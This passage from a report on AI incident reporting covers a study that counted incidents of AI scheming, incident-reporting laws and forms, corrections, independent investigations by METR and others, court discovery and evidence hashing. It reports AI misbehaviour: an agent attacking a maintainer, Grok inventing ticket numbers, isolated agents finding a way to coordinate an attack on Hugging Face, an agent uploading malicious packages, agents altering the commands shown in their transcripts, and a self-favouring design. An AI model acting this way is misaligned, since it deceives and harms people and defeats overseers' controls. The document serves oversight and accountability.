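| Software and people merged posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

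To check the scoring, two experts graded 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude's agreement with their joint score was 0.77. This suggests that Claude applied the scoring guide about as well as a person would. The test provides little evidence about false alarms, because the researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behavior, while in the real data only 895 of 183,420 posts passed, or about one in 200. If Claude wrongly accepted one in 500 of the 183,420 posts, about 370 of the 895 would be mistakes. A test on 52 posts is far too small to detect an error rate that low.

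The cases also vary greatly in strength. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, a score that allows for partial evidence, minor behavior or "some credibility concerns". The researchers' manual review focused on high scores and on behaviors of special interest. They told Claude to give lower scores to jokes, promotions and implausible claims, which should remove careless fakes. But a well-made fake screenshot can look just like a real one, and the researchers accept that some cases may not be authentic.

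Several of the published examples depend on a confession by the AI system. In one, a user confronted an agent about a design it had recommended, and the agent "admitted" that the design would have kept it in control. As with Anthropic's follow-up questions, a system can agree with an accusation whether or not the accusation is true. In the Grok example, over several months, the chatbot gave a user ticket numbers and waiting times for a review process that apparently did not exist. This is better evidence because xAI could check whether the process existed without relying on anything Grok wrote.

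Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. An agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and when the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later released its system prompt, which did not explicitly call for such behavior. The evidence therefore came from the agent's public actions, its target and its owner, rather than from one user's screenshot.

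The most quoted result was the rise in incidents the researchers counted, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Statistical tests make chance an unlikely explanation, but they can't identify the cause. The number of posts that passed the first filter grew only by a factor of 1.7, so more discussion of the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase, which leaves a factor of about 2.9 to explain. If people used agents three times as much by March, or posted clear screenshots three times as often, the count could have risen this much without any model becoming less obedient. Several popular agents, including OpenClaw, came out during those months.

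Shaffer Shane and colleagues state that their method can't determine how likely models are to scheme, because they don't know how many sessions went well, a number that AI companies have. The sample is also narrow, since most of the cases in 2026 came from software developers, according to Eastern Eye (2026). The collection is good evidence that certain failures occur in ordinary use, and it gives companies useful cases to check against their logs.

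Much of this caution was lost when the OECD monitor recorded the whole collection as a single incident, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). The entry lists fifteen articles, all about the same study, including two with the same Greek headline. The monitor's software labeled fourteen of them as incident reports and the other as a hazard report because "no direct harm has been reported". Atherton and McGregor's rules classify a study of a general pattern as an issue, and an editor could open separate records for well-documented events such as the attack on Shambaugh.

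A second entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), reports more than 300 cases in July, nearly double the number in June. June's count was therefore probably about half of the 319 in the month to 12 March. Unless the Centre changed its method, the count fell between March and June, and the "surge" returned it to roughly its March level.

### What the law requires companies to report

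Users can choose whether to post about a failure, but some companies have a legal duty to report. Sidhu and colleagues compared the laws in 2026:

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
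| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

California's term covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
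- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce such behavior

New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The amended version uses California's definition instead.

These definitions leave out many of the incidents people most want to know about. The EU definition requires actual harm, so a company wouldn't have to report a flaw like EchoLeak in Microsoft's Copilot if researchers found it before anyone exploited it. California's definition includes some deception before any harm occurs, but only if the developer is the one deceived. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer and nobody was injured, so that incident would probably not qualify.

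The table shows what the laws require, but some of these duties may not be in force yet. SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules for those systems. Providers should therefore check the current start date for their kind of system before relying on these deadlines.

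The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That would probably have been long enough in the invented case of the financial assistant. But the Act doesn't require providers to keep everything an investigator might want, such as the full text of every context window.

### What the official forms ask for

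The European Commission's draft templates ask for the dates on which an incident began, ended and became known. Sidhu and colleagues note that "end" could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. The templates identify a product by its number in an EU database, its serial or batch number and its software version. These identifiers work well for a medical device, but they may not capture a recent change to a chatbot's system prompt, which can affect its behavior.

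The OECD has proposed a common reporting form with 29 criteria, only seven of them mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm. A reporter would have to rate the incident's severity but could leave out its date and the name of the AI system.

ETSI, a European standards organization, turned the OECD's criteria into a format that computers can exchange. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) requires the same seven entries plus the format's version number. It sensibly calls for a lasting link to the supporting material and has an optional field for the steps needed to reproduce the incident. It has no separate fields for a file's hash, the reporter's confidence in each answer, or a correction, although a reporter could put these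 under "additional information".

The part of the format written for software also has mistakes in two field descriptions. The description of the supporting-material field is copied from the one for the system's developer, and the description of the reproduction field refers to actions taken in response. A programmer who relied on these descriptions could build a form with a space for a company's name where the link to the evidence should go.

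The OECD and ETSI also require the reporter to choose the AI system's relation to the incident from a list that includes "direct cause" and "contributing factor" but not "unknown". There is a space for other answers, but a hurried reporter may just choose the closest option, and a guess about the cause would then be searchable as if it were fact. The Commission's approach seems better because it asks for the likely cause at first and leaves the definite root cause to the final report.

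### Initial, follow-up and final reports

A company can often report within two days that a system failed, but rarely why. If the law required a full explanation immediately, companies would miss the deadline or guess, but if they could delay reporting until they had one, other users of the same system might suffer the same failure in the meantime.

Sidhu and colleagues propose reporting incidents in stages. The first report contains what the reporter can reasonably know, including the system, how people were using it, the type and approximate amount of harm, and any suspected causes. The authority that receives it assigns it a number. Follow-up and final reports use the same number, and each gets an automatic timestamp. The proposal also includes the labels "known", "estimated" and "unknown".

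Suppose a woman says that her husband was injured after following the kettle chatbot's advice to mix bleach with descaler. The reports might develop like this:

| Version | Date | What it states |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | 14 May | The chatbot posted the advice on 12 May. The man's wife says that he followed it and was injured. Cause and model version unknown |
| 2. Follow-up | 26 May | The company's log shows that the model wrote the reply, and names the version |
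| 3. Correction | 9 June | With the man's permission, the hospital confirms that it admitted him on 11 May, before the reply appeared. The claim of injury is withdrawn |
| 4. Final | 30 July | The chatbot had copied the advice from a web page, and the company has changed how it checks such pages |

The first version was not careless, since it attributed the claim of injury to the man's wife. Waiting until July would have left the dangerous advice unreported for eleven weeks.

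Staged reports have two weaknesses. The first version usually gets the most attention, and a company may never send the later ones. An authority could reduce the second problem by setting a date for the next report and publicly marking the record "no follow-up received" if the company misses it. Journalists can also report in stages by numbering the versions of a story and stating when they expect to know more.

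### Correcting a record that others have copied

By 9 June, several databases may have copied the claim that a chatbot injured a man. The correction has to reach all of them as well as the original page. If the publisher deletes the claim without explanation, someone who compares the page with a database will find a contradiction and won't know which is right.

A correction should have its own date and keep the original incident number. It should quote the withdrawn claim, state what replaces it, give the evidence for the change and list which claims still hold. In this case, the dangerous advice was real and only the claim of injury was wrong. The old version should stay available, with a notice at the top that links to the correction. Anthropic's revised account of its own incidents did much of this.

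A database should then attach the correction as a new report and rewrite its own summary, but leave the text of the earlier article unchanged as evidence of what people believed in May. The kettle case would probably also be reclassified from an incident to an issue, because under Atherton and McGregor's rules a wrong answer that nobody relied on is usually an issue.

Their guide tells editors to correct errors openly and to revise or reclassify a record if later evidence undermines its central claim. If nobody can support the claim that AI was involved, editors may remove the record from the incident collection. Dated notes about later developments are optional, but they should be compulsory when a central claim is reversed. Editors who remove a record should also leave a short page with its old number and the reason for removal, because copies will still refer to it. The database already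 does something similar when it merges two duplicate names, since the retired address leads to the surviving record.

Claims are hardest to correct once they have been copied from one database into another. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. If the database retracts a reported injury, the tracker may keep counting it until someone reruns the classification. Researchers who downloaded the data before the correction will have the old version indefinitely.

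Each copy should therefore store the original incident number, the version and the date it was copied. A tracker could then check regularly for newer versions and reclassify only the records that changed. When corrections alter a published total, the tracker should publish the old and new figures with the date of the change, so that readers don't mistake a correction for a fall in harm.

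## Who can check evidence that cannot be published?

The correction in the kettle case depended on a hospital's admission record and a company's log, and neither organization would publish its records in full. A log can expose a user's illness, a victim's password, a trade secret or an attack that still works. But a company that publishes only a summary is asking readers to trust it about its own failure. Four arrangements offer more than that:

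| Arrangement | Who chooses the evidence | Who can redact | Who may publish | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company publishes a redacted transcript | The company | The company | The company, after which anyone can quote it | The exact words of the runs that the company picked |
| An independent body gets access | The investigators, within an agreed scope | Usually the company | The investigators, on agreed terms | Their conclusions, and the evidence left after redaction |
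| The company files confidentially with a regulator | The company, within what the law demands | The regulator, in anything it releases | The regulator | Often only totals |
| A court orders disclosure | The opposing side asks, and a judge decides | The side that hands over the records, under the court's rules | Neither side, until the material enters the public court record | What the parties quote in open court |

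Anthropic's four hacking incidents involved seven runs, but it published the transcript of only one, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package. To its credit, Anthropic chose the run that worried it most, but another company could use the same freedom to choose the mildest.

The public learns least when companies file reports confidentially. Under California's SB 53, companies report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public can't request those reports. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary, but only of anonymized, combined information. The law has a better rule for the safety documents that companies must publish themselves. Companies may cut trade secrets from these documents, but they must describe and justify the cuts as far as secrecy allows and keep the full version for five years. They could follow the same rule for transcripts.

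### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

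They received about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI set the dates they could examine. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. According to The Decoder, METR had argued in July that outside investigators should ask whether training had reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's countermeasures would work. The report on Hugging Face is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it provides little evidence about whether OpenAI has solved the problem.

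OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the chain of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. The investigators paraphrased others and put each paraphrase in curly braces, so readers can tell the agents' words from the investigators'. According to a note on the first page, OpenAI cut nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report says otherwise.

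The investigators were originally going to spend two days on site. They then questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and came back for two more days. Their second report noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again to examine a fuller set. They learned only on that last visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was an agent's name. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have published a thinner report with at least one misreading in it. Even the final data lacked a small fraction of the activity.

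METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its experiments. Wijk and colleagues also admitted that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgment calls about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. No contract would reveal this pressure, so the admission helps readers, but they still can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

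### What Anthropic lets METR publish

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the terms Anthropic used before the autumn of 2026. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could redact any part of their review or veto it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. But a veto can make reviewers more cautious even if the company never uses it.

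Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a different arrangement on 15 October, giving METR access like an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks, and can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories defined in advance, but METR has to accept Anthropic's decisions about what falls into those categories.

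Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) described a wider power, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The company cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove details that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and say whether a finding depended on what was cut. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

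These rights let METR disagree with Anthropic in public, and a company that wanted only praise would not have agreed to them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers still can't work out who is right. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence behind its assessment had several plausible interpretations. When evidence clearly supports one conclusion, a trustworthy reviewer can report that conclusion and readers lose little, but when it is ambiguous, they need to see it to judge the reviewer's interpretation.

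A reviewer who sees the full report can at least check whether the company redacted it honestly. In October 2025, METR compared the full and public versions of an Anthropic risk report and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. METR (2026) assessed the redactions in a later report against four criteria. Companies could allow this kind of review for any incident report without publishing the redacted material.

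METR's investigation of Anthropic's four hacking incidents has its own agreement, which covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permits Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement runs for eight weeks and both sides can extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR's published reviews from October and November deal with other subjects, so they don't confirm or correct Anthropic's account of the incidents. Preparing for the investigation led Anthropic to discover the fourth incident. AISI also planned a METR review of its own incident, but in August the two organizations were still working out the scope.

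An agreement could also let the company delay a report. A short delay is reasonable while the company repairs a flaw that attackers could use. A delay is much harder to defend if it holds back a critical report until after the model it covers is released. Each report should therefore state how long the company delayed it and why.

### Can an invited investigator be independent?

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close ties to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that if METR were bound by the rules for accountants, it would probably have to withdraw from checking Anthropic.

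The objection about authority seems the strongest. The NTSB, which investigates accidents, can demand records by law, whereas METR depends on an invitation. This matters most when a company has something serious to hide, since it can choose not to invite anyone. The objection about social ties is a weaker reason to ignore a report that criticizes the company, because friendship would tend to make METR too kind. Gyges also wrote in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto for the new arrangement, but an agreement that a company can end doesn't give METR legal authority.

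Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Public money and a legal right of access would address much of Gyges' criticism, but they wouldn't supply expertise. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers expertise as necessary as access, according to EconoTimes.

Even a fully independent reviewer may not be able to settle what the evidence shows. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, pointed out that an auditor needs clear claims and settled methods, and that neither yet exists for the risk of losing control of AI. She is one of the METR staff who investigated OpenAI, though she was giving her own views. If experts disagree about what the evidence means, the public gets an opinion from a private review and has no way to improve on it. Her argument is weaker for simple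 facts about an incident. One competent reviewer can confirm from a log whether an agent deleted a database, and other experts would seldom need to see it.

### Twenty million conversations in court

A court can force a company to hand over records that it would never share voluntarily. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. The case is about copyright, but the newspaper wanted records of what ChatGPT had written, which is the same evidence that many people harmed by a chatbot want.

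OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it. On 13 May 2025, in a lawsuit against the company, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order affected millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. One user tried to intervene and called the order mass surveillance, but Wang replied that a private company keeping records for a lawsuit was not mass surveillance. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already saved.

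The parties then argued about how many logs OpenAI had to share. The newspaper's side had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations, but in November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample after removing details that identified users. OpenAI objected that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. Wang refused to change her decision, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on 5 January 2026.

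The judges gave three answers to the privacy objection: the sample was a tiny part of OpenAI's tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited who could see the rest. Stein added that users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the government secretly taps. This is a fair legal distinction, but it won't reassure someone who deleted a conversation and expected it to disappear. Removing names can't fully protect a person who described an unusual illness or a family dispute.

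OpenAI's 99.99% figure is less persuasive than it sounds, because 0.01% of 20 million conversations is still 2,000. The irrelevant conversations are also useful, because any estimate of how often ChatGPT copies articles has to include them in the denominator. If OpenAI had run the search itself, it would have chosen the evidence for a case in which it is the defendant.

A random sample is good for estimating rates but poor for finding a particular event. Something that happens in one conversation per million should appear about twenty times in a sample of 20 million, but something that happens once per 100 million has an 82% chance of not appearing. In a case about one person, such as the Raines' lawsuit, a court needs everything from that person's account, so it can order the company to preserve that account without preserving the conversations of millions of other users.

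The public may see very little of what a court obtains. Lawyers and their experts can read the 20 million conversations, but the protective order prevents them from publishing what they find. Everyone else learns only what the parties or the judge put in public filings, and each side will quote the parts that help it.

### A hash of evidence that nobody can see yet

A company can make later checks more reliable by publishing a hash of its evidence on the day it discovers an incident, even if it hasn't yet agreed to show anyone the evidence. Suppose it discovers on 3 June that its agent broke into a stranger's server. It can't publish the transcript because it contains a working password, but it can put the transcript and related logs in one file, add a long random number, and publish the file's hash. If an investigator receives the file in November, a matching hash will show that nobody has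 changed it since June.

The random number protects secrets that someone could guess. Without it, a person who suspected that a short record read "user 4471 logged in at 09:12" could hash that sentence and see whether the code matched. If the file also contains a random number, they would have to guess that number too.

The same method can show whether a company has tampered with a redacted transcript. The company hashes each message together with its own random number, lists the hashes in order, and publishes a hash of the list. Later, it can release messages 1 to 40 with their random numbers, but only the hashes for messages 41 to 55. Readers can then confirm that the first 40 messages are unaltered and that 15 are hidden. If the company dropped a message from the middle, the list would no longer match its published hash.

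None of this proves that the evidence is complete. If Anthropic had published a hash of the 141,000 transcripts it scanned in July, every later check would have passed, but the fourth incident would still have been missing.

A matching hash doesn't prove that the record is accurate either. In about 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had swapped a command they appeared to run for a different one, though only on a small scale. The hash of such a transcript would still match, even though the transcript shows the wrong command.

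To check that the file is complete, an investigator needs a count from another source. If the software that launches the agents lists 122 runs and the company hands over 119 transcripts, three are missing. Bills for computing time and the victim's server logs can also expose gaps. The company can also automatically publish a hash of all its new logs every hour. This commits it to the contents before it knows which logs would embarrass it. If it later deleted one, the remaining logs would not match the published hash.
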